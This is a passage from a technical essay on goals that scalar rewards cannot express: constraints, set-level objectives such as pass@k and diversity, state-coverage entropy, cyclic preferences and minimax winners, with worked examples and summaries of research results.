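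A penalty can't single out this policy. If the designer adds 100 minutes for each accident, the fast route's expected total is 6 + 0.04 × 100 = 10 minutes, the same as the slow route's, and every mixture of the two ties. If the penalty is slightly smaller, the robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit, and if it is slightly larger, the robot always takes the slow route.

Defenders of scalar reward can reply that nobody wants a robot to be reckless on a quarter of its runs. The hospital may have chosen 1% because a limit is easy to state and check, and after seeing the result it might prefer to assign accidents a fixed penalty instead. This reply is good when the limit stands in for a trade-off that nobody has worked out, but weaker when the limit is itself the requirement, for example because a regulator licenses robots by their accident rate. The operator then cares about the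 accident rate across many runs, which no score for a single run can represent.

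## The case for judging sets of outcomes together

Suppose the hospital sends out two identical robots at the same moment. Each can take the left corridor (L) or the right corridor (R), and the hospital wants them to take different ones so that they don't block each other. The robots run the same policy and can't communicate. If the policy chooses L with probability p, the chance that the robots differ is

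p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it is highest at p = ½, where it equals ½. The best policy is therefore for each robot to toss a coin.

No score for a single run ranks the policies this way. If L scores s(L) and R scores s(R), the policy's average score is

p s(L) + (1 − p) s(R),

which is a straight line in p. At p = ½ it lies halfway between its values at p = 0 and p = 1, so it can't be higher than both. As with strict priorities, memory doesn't help. The list of numbers that solved that problem doesn't work here either, because the average of each entry is also a straight line. The goal violates even weak independence: "always L" and "always R" are equally bad, but a mixture of them is better than both.

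Comparing single runs has the same limitation. Suppose a person watches one run from a policy p and one from a policy q, prefers L to R with probability c, and picks at random when both runs take the same corridor. Then p wins with probability

c p(1 − q) + (1 − c)(1 − p)q + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (c − ½)(p − q).

The lead over 50% is a constant times p − q. The coin-tossing policy beats "always R" only if c is above ½, and it beats "always L" only if c is below ½, so it can't beat both.

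The person has to see two runs from each policy. Suppose they prefer a pair of runs that use different corridors to a pair that use the same one, and otherwise pick at random. Then p beats q with probability ½ + ½[2p(1 − p) − 2q(1 − q)], so the coin-tossing policy now wins 75% of its comparisons with either fixed policy. Engineers could fit a Bradley–Terry model to these answers, but the model would have to score pairs of runs rather than single runs.

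### Success in several attempts

Programmers often ask a language model for several answers to a problem and run each through a test or a proof checker. They succeed if at least one answer is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here are three policies on a set of two problems:

| Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average with one attempt | Average with two attempts |
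|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The third row shows the success rates of a policy that chooses at random between the first two before each attempt. Any score for single answers puts this policy halfway between the other two, but it does better than both when given two attempts.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains why a model has to choose between the problems by assuming that it draws on strategies that several problems share. Suppose method A solves only problem 1, method B solves only problem 2, and the model can't tell which problem needs which method. If it picks A with probability w, its average chance of solving a problem in two attempts is ½ + w(1 − w), which is highest at w = ½, as with the two robots.

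Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, then any shift between strategies that raises average success on one attempt must lower success on some problem. This can fail if each strategy is only the best on some problem. In one of Liu's examples, two specialists each solve their own problem every time and the other's 90% of the time, while a generalist solves both 96% of the time and is the best on a third problem. Moving probability from the specialists to the generalist in the right proportions lowers success on none of the three. The conflict also disappears if the model has a separate policy for each problem.

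The theorem is relevant to a dispute about language models. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with six algorithms. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), they found that the trained models' advantage could reverse when models were given many attempts, and concluded that training sharpens what a model can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the reversal to polarisation, in which training brings the chance of solving some problems closer to certainty and lowers it for others. Liu's model fits this account, but it treats the set of strategies as fixed, so it can't show whether training discovers new ones.

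With only one problem, the number of attempts doesn't affect the order of policies, because the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, always rises with the success rate p. For example, success rates of 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.51 and 0.75 with two attempts. An ordinary reward of 1 for each correct answer therefore still ranks the policies correctly.

The number of attempts affects which problems training concentrates on. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, for each problem, training for k attempts weights the ordinary update by the chance that k − 1 other attempts all fail. With four attempts, this weight is 0.9³ = 0.729 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.1³ = 0.001 for one it solves 90% of the time.

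When answers have degrees of quality, even a single problem can require a set-level goal. Suppose the hospital asks for two draft rotas and keeps the better one. Policy A always writes a rota worth 5. Policy B writes one worth 9 a third of the time and one worth 0 otherwise. The better of two drafts from A is worth 5, and from B it is worth 9 × (1 − (⅔)²) = 5 on average, so the policies tie. But if the model tosses a coin before each draft to choose between A and B, the better draft is worth

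9 × 11/36 + 5 × 21/36 = 5⅔.

A good draft from B is an extra benefit, and A's draft is a fallback when B's fails. If the two policies tie, no score for single drafts can rank their mixture above them.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give an example in which the best policy becomes riskier as the number of attempts, k, grows. Each attempt produces a number x and earns x² if x is between 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise. The agent can choose only the average of x, since each attempt has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With more attempts, it should aim closer to 1. More of them will overshoot, but only one has to land just below the limit.

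Training for several attempts also changes the results of real models. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large model on programming contests, while Walder and Karkhanis trained two smaller ones on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model and test | Attempts it trained for | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
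|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 1 | 22.2 | 42.6 (16 attempts) |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 8 | 20.7 | 48.4 (16 attempts) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1 | 51.2 | 56.8 (16 attempts) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 8 | 48.6 | 61.9 (16 attempts) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, programming | 1 | 26.2 | 39.8 (100 attempts) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, programming | 8 | 20.6 | 51.8 (100 attempts) |

In each case, training for eight attempts lowered accuracy on the first attempt but raised it by more over many attempts. This loss isn't inevitable, since Walder and Karkhanis found that changing k during training could improve both measures. The difference also depends on how hard the problems are. On an easier mathematics set, where the 70B model already solved about 90% of the training problems within four attempts, Tang and colleagues found no clear advantage from training for several attempts.

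### Set reinforcement learning

Success in k attempts is one example of a more general scheme. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, define set reinforcement learning as the problem of choosing a policy to maximise

E[f(τ₁, …, τₙ)],

where the policy produces the n trajectories independently and f gives the whole set one number. They add a condition to exclude ordinary reinforcement learning in disguise. There must be no function g of a single trajectory, fixed in advance, whose average equals the average of f for every policy. If f is the mean of the n returns, for example, g can be the return, so this isn't set reinforcement learning.

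The condition concerns an objective's values rather than how it ranks policies. If a policy solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts is 1 − (1 − p)². This objective meets the condition because it isn't linear in p, even though an ordinary reward ranks the policies in the same order. Set reinforcement learning therefore includes some goals that a scalar reward can express.

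If g may change with the policy, it always exists. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poly-EPO* that we can score a single output by the average value of the sets it would belong to if the current policy supplied the other members. For the two robots, L then scores 1 − p, the chance that the other robot takes R, and R scores p. If the robots take L 90% of the time, L scores 0.1 and R scores 0.9, so training makes R more common. At p = ½ the scores are equal and training stops favoring either one. A designer couldn't write this reward down in advance, because it depends on the current policy.

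Hamid and colleagues wanted to stop reinforcement learning from reducing an agent's behaviour to a few successful habits. They use a set score that they call a polychromic objective:

f = (average return of the n runs) × (diversity of the n runs).

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. In their experiments, the diversity of a set is the share of its runs that are distinct, or 0 if all the runs are the same. Here are some possible sets of four runs, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

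| Set of four runs | Average return | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed in the same way | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three succeed, and the set contains two distinct behaviours | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Two succeed, and all four are distinct | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None succeed, and all four are distinct | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A set of two successful runs scores 1 if the runs differ and 0 if they don't, which matches the hospital's goal for its two robots.

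During training, every run in a set receives the same learning signal, which is the set's score minus the average score of sets from the same starting point. A failed run can therefore become more likely if it belongs to a set that scores above average. Hamid and colleagues want this effect because an unusual approach may fail several times before the agent learns to carry it out well.

The table also shows why few people would adopt this score as their final goal. The score ranks a set with two failures out of four above a set of four identical successes, and no hospital would want that for its medicine deliveries. Hamid and colleagues use the score to train agents and then measure how often the agents succeed, so their experiments test whether a set-level objective is a good way to reach ordinary goals.

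### Results in grid worlds and hidden graphs

In the ideal version of the method, the agent would try n actions in every state it reaches. With n = 4, that would produce over a million branches after ten steps. Hamid and colleagues instead choose a few states along each run, restart the agent from each of them eight times, and group the new runs into sets of four. They build this into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and call the result polychromic PPO.

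They tested it in BabyAI and Minigrid, two families of simulated grid worlds with rooms, locked doors and objects. In BabyAI the agent also receives an instruction, such as to go to the red ball. The agents first learned from expert demonstrations and then trained by reinforcement learning on 50 fixed layouts per task. Two runs counted as distinct if the agent visited different sets of rooms. The comparison methods were PPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, each with and without a bonus for rarely tried actions. The table gives success rates in per cent, using whichever of these four did best in each case:

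| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Best comparison method | Polychromic PPO | Best comparison method, new starting rooms | Polychromic PPO, new starting rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.4 | 80.2 | 41.3 | 60.6 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 47.8 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 38.8 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 34.3 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 82.7 | 88.7 |

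Polychromic PPO was clearly ahead on three of the five tasks from the usual starting points and about level on the other two. It was ahead on all five when the researchers moved the agent to other rooms. This fits the idea that an agent that knows several routes copes better when its usual route no longer applies.

The difference also appeared when agents made repeated attempts at the BabyAI tasks. Given many attempts, agents trained with PPO or REINFORCE solved fewer layouts than the original agent had before reinforcement learning, even though they had practised on those layouts. Polychromic PPO equalled or beat the original agent at almost every number of attempts. It kept solving new layouts until about 80 attempts, whereas the comparison methods levelled off at around 20.

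In a third test, Algorithmic Creativity, a small language model had to name triangles in graphs of 999 nodes. The model never saw a graph directly and learned its connections from examples and rewards. PPO produced more valid triangles than the original model, but fewer distinct ones and fewer that were absent from the training data. Polychromic PPO produced slightly fewer valid triangles than PPO but outperformed every other method on variety and novelty.

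Polychromic PPO differs from PPO in both its objective and its use of restarts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scoring sets. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state and a usable measure of diversity. Counting rooms is easy, but Hamid and colleagues expect such measures to be harder to design for tasks like continuous robot control.

### Who gets the credit

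Hamid and colleagues treat the shared learning signal as a defining feature of set reinforcement learning, and contrast it with the individual credit that Tang and colleagues give each attempt. For attempt i, this credit is

f(all k attempts) − f(all attempts except i).

If only one of four answers is right, it gets a credit of 1 and the others get 0. If two are right, all four get 0, because the set would still succeed if either right answer were removed. Under the shared signal, all four would get equal credit in both cases.

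Tang and colleagues prove that individual credit gives the correct gradient for the original set score on average, so both ways of assigning credit optimize the same goal. The second term doesn't depend on attempt i, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and only makes individual updates less noisy. Whether a goal is set-level therefore depends on f and not on how credit is shared, which is a choice about how to learn.

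*Poly-EPO* also scores answers in sets, but it doesn't give every answer in a set the same credit. It samples several answers to each question and forms smaller sets from them (eight answers make 70 sets of four). Each answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets. Orney and colleagues prove that this also gives the correct gradient, up to a constant factor, so engineers can use it in standard algorithms for training language models.

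Other small changes do alter the goal. Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean credit from each attempt's credit, so that the credits in each set add up to zero, and they show that the agent then optimises its result for k − 1 attempts instead of k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a way to compute credit when only the best of several graded answers counts, designed so that the credit averages zero.

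### Set scores for language models

Two methods from 2026 apply set-level diversity to mathematical reasoning. In *Poly-EPO*, a second language model sorts the answers by reasoning strategy, and a set's diversity is the number of strategies in it divided by the number of answers. Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with models trained with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, and with a version of GRPO that gave each answer a diversity bonus. Both comparison models did worse than the original model from about 32 attempts. *Poly-EPO* improved more as the number of attempts grew, with gains of up to 20% on the test sets.

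The bonus sorted answers the same way, so the difference came from how it combined diversity with correctness. Suppose an answer's reward is its correctness plus λ times its diversity, and the model is right with probability p. A wrong answer then becomes more likely only if its diversity exceeds the average by at least p/λ. Diversity can't exceed 1, so with λ = ½ the bonus stops encouraging unusual wrong answers once the model is right more than half the time. If the score instead multiplies a whole set's correctness by its diversity, the correct answers in the set can still raise the reward for an unusual wrong one.

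*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how similar in meaning the sampled answers are, and credits each answer with the diversity the set would lose without it. It adds this credit, with an adjustable weight, to the ordinary one. For a 7-billion-parameter model making a single attempt, adding the diversity credit to GRPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a stronger algorithm, raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.8%. Variety does not directly help a single attempt, so the set-level term seems to have helped the model find better answers during training.

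### Covering states evenly

Some goals concern how an agent divides its time. A hospital might want a cleaning robot to visit every ward about equally often, or an engineer might want an agent to explore the whole of a new environment before receiving a task. The usual measure is visitation entropy. If d(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s, it is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s), summed over all states.

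It is 0 when the agent spends all its time in one state and highest when it divides its time equally.

Suppose the cleaning robot picks one of two wards at the start of each run and stays there. If it picks the left ward with probability p, then across many runs it spends a fraction p of its time there and 1 − p in the other ward. The entropy of this split is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at p = ½, about 0.33 at p = 0.9, and 0 at p = 1. No Markov reward makes p = ½ the only best policy, because in a finite environment every Markov reward has a deterministic optimal policy. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to prove that no fixed reward can have exactly the same best policies as an entropy goal in every environment. The paper's solution is a reward that changes during training.

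A bonus for random actions is different, because an agent that acts at random may still spend most of its time near its starting point. It also isn't equivalent to memory, since Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines and rewards with a term of this kind can each express some rankings of policies that the other can't.

Entropy goals are also ambiguous about the number of runs. The formula above uses the average division of time, which describes infinitely many runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers often care about one run or a few. For an ordinary reward, it makes no difference whether we average the runs before or after scoring them. For entropy it does. Here is the cleaning robot's average entropy at p = ½ if we combine its time over a fixed number of runs and then compute the entropy:

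| Runs combined | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.54 |
| Infinitely many | 0.69 |

A single run always scores 0, because the robot never leaves its ward. Two runs score ln 2 if the robot picks a different ward in each and 0 otherwise, so the average score for two runs is 2p(1 − p) ln 2. This average is the two-robot goal multiplied by a constant.

If the robot can change wards during a run, the number of runs also affects which policy is best. Over four steps, a robot that alternates between wards and one that tosses a coin at each step both divide their time equally on average, so they tie over infinitely many runs. In a single run, the alternating robot always scores 0.69, while the coin-tossing robot averages 0.54 because it sometimes spends three or four steps in the same ward.

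Mutti and colleagues prove that optimising for infinitely many runs when only n will take place causes a loss at most proportional to 1/√n, so the loss matters most when n is small. Their example is a robot that trains in a simulator and then has to do a job once. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that the number of runs can also matter when each run never ends.

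With only one run, even coverage becomes a goal for a single trajectory instead of a set, and a history-based reward can express it by scoring the run's entropy. Mutti and colleagues likewise convert the one-run problem into an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are histories. Even coverage is difficult to express with a scalar reward only when the hospital wants it across several runs and doesn't need it within each one.

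### A number for the whole set

A defender of scalar reward can correctly reply that f is still a single number. The theory behind it is also the same. If the outcomes are pairs of runs, the hospital's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the score is 1 for a pair whose runs take different corridors and 0 for any other pair.

The violation of independence came from treating single runs as the outcomes. If the hospital tosses one coin and sends both robots left or both right, the result is a mixture of the pairs LL and RR and scores 0, as linearity requires. If each robot tosses its own coin, all four pairs are equally likely and the score is ½. So mixing the robots' policies is different from mixing pairs of runs.

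A set-level goal is consistent with the claim that some scalar can represent a rational preference, but the scalar may have to score a set of runs rather than a single run. In preference training, a reward model that scores one response at a time can't represent such a goal, however many comparisons engineers collect.

Scoring sets of a fixed size can't express every goal about distributions either. For a policy that chooses L with probability p, the average of any score for sets of n runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. To express the earlier goal that some trajectory occur at least half the time, with no preference beyond that, this polynomial would have to be constant for every p from ½ to 1. But a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it couldn't rank any policy below the threshold as worse. No score can express this goal exactly, however large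 the sets are.

### One long run with memory

Another reply is to treat all the attempts as one long trajectory. The pair of trips becomes a single run, and a reward that depends on the run's history can express the goal.

But this changes what the agent can do. An agent that makes both trips and remembers the first can go left and then right, which succeeds every time, whereas the two separate robots succeed at most half the time. On the two mathematics problems, an agent with memory can try method A and then method B, which solves both problems for certain, compared with 0.75 for independent attempts. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) uses this more generous definition of success in k attempts, in which the policy produces all k answers together and each may depend on the others.

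When the hospital can use one agent with memory, it should, and the reply succeeds. Someone who asks a chatbot for five different suggestions in one conversation does not need independent attempts either. The reply fails when copies of a policy act separately, as with robots out of radio contact or a chatbot that answers thousands of people in separate conversations. A publisher might want those people to receive varied book recommendations, but no single conversation contains the information needed to arrange this.

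The designer could keep the long run but prevent the agent from remembering its earlier attempts. The reward is then an ordinary history-based one, and the best policy is again to toss a coin. But the problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process, because the agent can't observe the part of the history that the reward depends on. Some deterministic policy would be optimal if the agent had full information, but here every deterministic policy sends both robots down the same corridor, so an algorithm that searches only deterministic policies will always score 0.

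## The case for preferences with no score behind them

A nurse, a porter and a manager have to choose one of three routes for the hospital robot. Each of them scores the routes, and in any comparison each prefers the route with the higher score:

| | Route a | Route b | Route c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Porter | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Manager | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each person's preferences are consistent. The nurse ranks the routes c, a, b from best to worst, the porter ranks them b, c, a, and the manager ranks them a, b, c. But if they vote on two routes at a time, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. No score can reproduce these results, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a.

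The numbers come from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which defines the preference for one option over another as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Here that probability is ⅔ for each step of the cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in the 18th century.

The earlier repairs don't help with cyclic preferences. The options are already complete runs, so memory adds no information. A list of scores solved the problem of strict priorities, but it still ranks the options from best to worst, and a ranking can't contain a cycle.

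### Cycles from chance

The same numbers can produce a cycle even when nobody disagrees. Suppose the numbers are doses delivered, and everyone thinks more is better. Policy A delivers 2, 4 or 9 doses with equal probability, policy B delivers 1, 6 or 8, and policy C delivers 3, 5 or 7. We compare two policies by running each once and seeing which delivers more.

A's and B's results can pair in nine equally likely ways. A wins five of them, because 9 beats all three of B's results and 2 and 4 each beat 1. B wins five of nine against C, because 8 beats all three of C's results and 6 beats 3 and 5. C wins five of nine against A, because 7 and 5 each beat 2 and 4, and 3 beats 2. So each policy beats the next with probability 5/9. Munos and colleagues note the resemblance to non-transitive dice, a classic puzzle in which each die tends to beat the next in a circle.

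In this case every trajectory does have a number, and all three policies average 5 doses, so they have equal expected return. The cycle appears only because we count wins, which treats a win by one dose the same as a win by eight. A hospital that cares about doses should average them and ignore the cycle. The example is therefore weaker evidence against scalar reward than the vote is, but it matters to an engineer who only has records of which run won.

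The cycle also depends on what the robot can control. If some policy could deliver nine doses every time, no other policy would beat it.

### Why no fitted score matches a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two options' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. In the vote, each route beats the next with probability ⅔, so the odds are 2 to 1 and each difference has to be ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding the three differences gives

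[R(a) − R(b)] + [R(b) − R(c)] + [R(c) − R(a)] = 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08.

But every score on the left appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum must be 0, and no scores fit. If the data contain each pair equally often, the closest fit gives all three routes the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, no matter how many votes there are.

A Bradley–Terry fit can also go wrong when there is no cycle. Suppose a beats b 55% of the time, a beats c 55% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. The majorities rank the options a, b, c, which scores of 3, 2 and 1 would reproduce, but the fitted scores put b first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the model ranks options by their average win rate against the options in the data, a voting rule known as the Borda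 count. Option b averages 67.5% against the other two, while a averages 55%.

Some people would defend b as the better compromise, since the Borda count favours options that do reasonably well against every other option. Either way, only a cycle proves that no score exists, so a poor Bradley–Terry fit is not enough.

### Richer representations expose more cycles

In a reward model for language, a large network turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer turns the embedding into a score. So two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask how the detail in the embedding affects how well the scores fit people's combined preferences when those preferences contain cycles.

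The example has the same three-way cycle with probabilities of ⅔. Suppose hospital route a passes the lift, b passes the canteen, and c passes both. A model that records only whether a route passes the lift gives a and c the same score, so it predicts 50% for that pair when c wins two times in three. A model that records both features can give each route a different score, but it still can't fit the cycle, because the score differences would have to add up to 3 ln 2 to match the probabilities and differences around a cycle always add up to 0.

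Dong and colleagues prove that a model's excess loss, which measures how far its predictions fall short of the true probabilities, splits exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from comparisons that the model can distinguish but no score can reproduce. In the example, predicting 50% when the truth is ⅔ adds about 0.057 to the loss for each comparison of two different routes. For the model that records only the lift, this is all embedding loss. Route a beats b two times in three and c beats b one time in three, so when the model treats a and c as the same, every comparison looks even and equal scores fit perfectly. For the model that records both features, it is all agreement cost.

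The paper proves general lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost. As the embedding becomes more detailed, the bound on the embedding loss never rises and the bound on the agreement cost never falls. The result extends to Direct Preference Optimization. The paper also shows that training the embedding and the score together is not guaranteed to find the best balance. In tests on synthetic data and on human judgements of jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, more detail reduced the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

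Cycles alone can't explain that last finding. A more detailed model can always give the same scores as a coarser one, so if both fit the data as well as possible, the detailed model's total loss can't be higher. A loss that is lowest at an intermediate level of detail must come from imperfect fitting or from restrictions on the scores, and the theory does restrict them by limiting how extreme the model's predictions may be. The result is good evidence that more detail won't remove a cycle, but it gives engineers little reason to hide details from a reward model.

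### The minimax winner

When preferences form a cycle, every option in it loses to another, so none is best in the ordinary sense. The theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues guarantees an optimal policy without a reward function, but it doesn't apply here because it requires transitive preferences.

The usual replacement is the minimax winner, a policy, possibly randomised, that no other policy beats more than half the time. Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984) studied it in voting theory, where it is called a maximal lottery. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to machine learning as the von Neumann winner, for systems that learn from comparisons such as which of two sets of search results a user prefers.

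A minimax winner exists for any finite set of options, whatever the win probabilities are. Suppose two players each choose a mixture of the options, and the first player's payoff is the probability that their mixture wins, minus ½. If both choose the same mixture, the payoff is 0. So the first player can't guarantee more than 0, because the second could copy their mixture, and the second can't hold the first below 0, because the first could copy theirs. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the best payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second can hold them, so both are 0. Some mixture therefore guarantees the first player a payoff of at least 0, which means that it wins at least half the time against every rival.

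Here is a cycle with unequal margins. Route a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with probability 0.7, and c beats a with probability 0.8. Let the winner choose a, b and c with probabilities x, y and z. Against a, it loses 0.1 for each unit of b and gains 0.3 for each unit of c, relative to an even contest. Setting the total to zero, and doing the same for b and c, gives

against a: −0.1y + 0.3z = 0, so y = 3z

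against b: 0.1x − 0.2z = 0, so x = 2z

against c: −0.3x + 0.2y = 0, which the first two results already satisfy.

The probabilities add up to 1, so z = 1/6, and the winner chooses a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. It wins against a, for example, with probability ⅓ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 + ⅙ × 0.8 = 0.5.

In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Route c beats a by the largest margin, but this raises the probability of b, which beats c. Route c gets the smallest probability because the margin between a and b is the smallest.

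| Route | Average win rate against the other two | Share in the minimax winner |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| b | 0.55 | 1/2 |
| c | 0.55 | 1/6 |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal amounts of data on each pair would give b and c equal scores and rank a below them. An agent that maximised this score might always choose c, which loses to b 70% of the time.

No other reward makes the winning mixture the only optimum either. Expected return is linear, so the mixture can be optimal only if a, b and c tie, and then always choosing c is optimal too. Engineers usually add a penalty for departing from the starting model, which can make a mixture the only optimum. But with the fitted scores and a starting model that favours no route, b and c would still be equally likely, rather than in a three-to-one ratio.

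The minimax winner has other advantages. Dudík and colleagues note that if one option beats every other, it is the only minimax winner. Duplicating an option also doesn't change the result. If the hospital lists route c twice, the two entries share c's probability of 1/6. The Borda scores do change. Route b now has two opponents that it beats 70% of the time, so its average rises to 0.6, while c's falls to about 0.53, which breaks their tie. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a natural problem for language models, which often produce many near-copies of the same answer.

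### Learning by comparing a policy with itself

If the rival policy is fixed, a scalar reward is enough. Each run's reward is the probability that it beats a run from the rival, and the average reward is the policy's win rate. A minimax winner, however, must do well against every rival, including ones chosen to exploit its weaknesses. Engineers could train two agents against each other, but this is often unstable.

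Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one agent is enough. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy several times.
2. Have a person or a preference model compare the runs in pairs.
3. Give each run a reward based on how often it wins, and divide that reward equally among its steps.
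4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The practical version compares each new run with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones, so it doesn't need a fresh batch for every update.

In the cycle with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, suppose the agent starts by choosing the three routes equally often. Against this mixture, a wins 43% of the time and b and c each win 53%, so the agent shifts towards b and c. If it came to choose only b and c, equally often, b would win 60% of the time and a and c 40%, so the agent would shift towards b. Once it chose b nearly always, a would win about 60% of the time, and the agent would shift back towards a. The reward changes because it depends on what the agent currently does, like the reward for two robots that should take different corridors.

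Simulating one player is enough if both players start with the same policy and update it by the same rule. Each player's loss is the other's gain, so when their policies match, both receive the same feedback. Their policies therefore still match after every update.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies during training, which picks one of them at random for each run, approaches a minimax winner. The proof requires a no-regret learning algorithm, meaning one whose regret per round shrinks to zero. Regret is how much worse the agent did than the best fixed policy in hindsight. If a single policy clearly beats all the others, the method approaches it faster, and its error after T rounds shrinks roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

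Swamy and colleagues also prove that both ordinary reward-based training and Direct Preference Optimization can miss the minimax winner. Their proof uses three options and a winner that chooses two of them with equal probability, between ⅓ and ½, and the third with the remaining probability. A reward can make one option best, or make two or all three tie for best. If the agent divides its choices evenly among the best options, it chooses one every time, two half the time each, or all three a third of the time each, and none of these is the winner. They add that engineers who refit the reward often enough on fresh comparisons may still find the winner on average.

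They also say that when a reward function explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises it. That needs a condition, which Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, include: the environment must be deterministic. Numbers from Munos and colleagues show what chance can do. Three outcomes have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose one action leads to the first outcome two thirds of the time and to the second one third of the time, for an average of 0.73. Another action always leads to the third outcome, for an average of 0.69. The first action has the higher expected reward. But the third outcome beats the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 2/11, so the second action wins overall with probability

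⅔ × 2/3 + ⅓ × 2/11 = 50/99,

or slightly more than half. A score can therefore fit every comparison perfectly while its average favours a different policy from the one that wins more comparisons.

### Tests with simulated preferences

In 2024, Swamy and colleagues used computer-generated preferences to compare SPO with an agent that learned a reward model from the same kind of comparisons and kept updating it during training.

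The first test combined three groups in various proportions. Each group had consistent preferences over three options, but together their preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly in each case, while the agent with a reward model typically settled on a single option. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the theory, because the researchers could calculate the correct answer.

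The second test used a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, on a flat surface divided into eight slices like a pizza. A run that ended in one slice lost to a run that ended in the next slice around the circle, and within a slice the run that ended further from the centre won. By symmetry, a minimax winner should end in every direction equally often and keep away from the centre. During training, the robot's final positions traced a circle of radius 10 around the centre. The theorem is also about an average over training, so someone who kept only the last policy could get a robot that always walks the same way. Any such robot loses to one that walks to the next slice.

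In the third test, the agent had to earn as much as possible over a whole run while staying below a limit in the last quarter. An agent that earned at a steady rate could collect at most four times the limit, so doing better required earning freely at first and then slowing down. SPO consistently earned more than that, while the agent with a reward model often struggled to. But this goal can be scored by giving each run its total earnings if it respects the limit and a very low number if it doesn't. The learned reward depended only on the current state and action, so the test shows the harm from leaving out memory, not from assuming a score.

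On tasks without preference cycles or special limits, SPO did at least as well as the reward model when the comparisons were always correct. When the researchers reversed some of the answers at random, SPO still did as well on some tasks but noticeably worse on others. They suggest that learning a reward model averages out some of the errors.

### From games to language models

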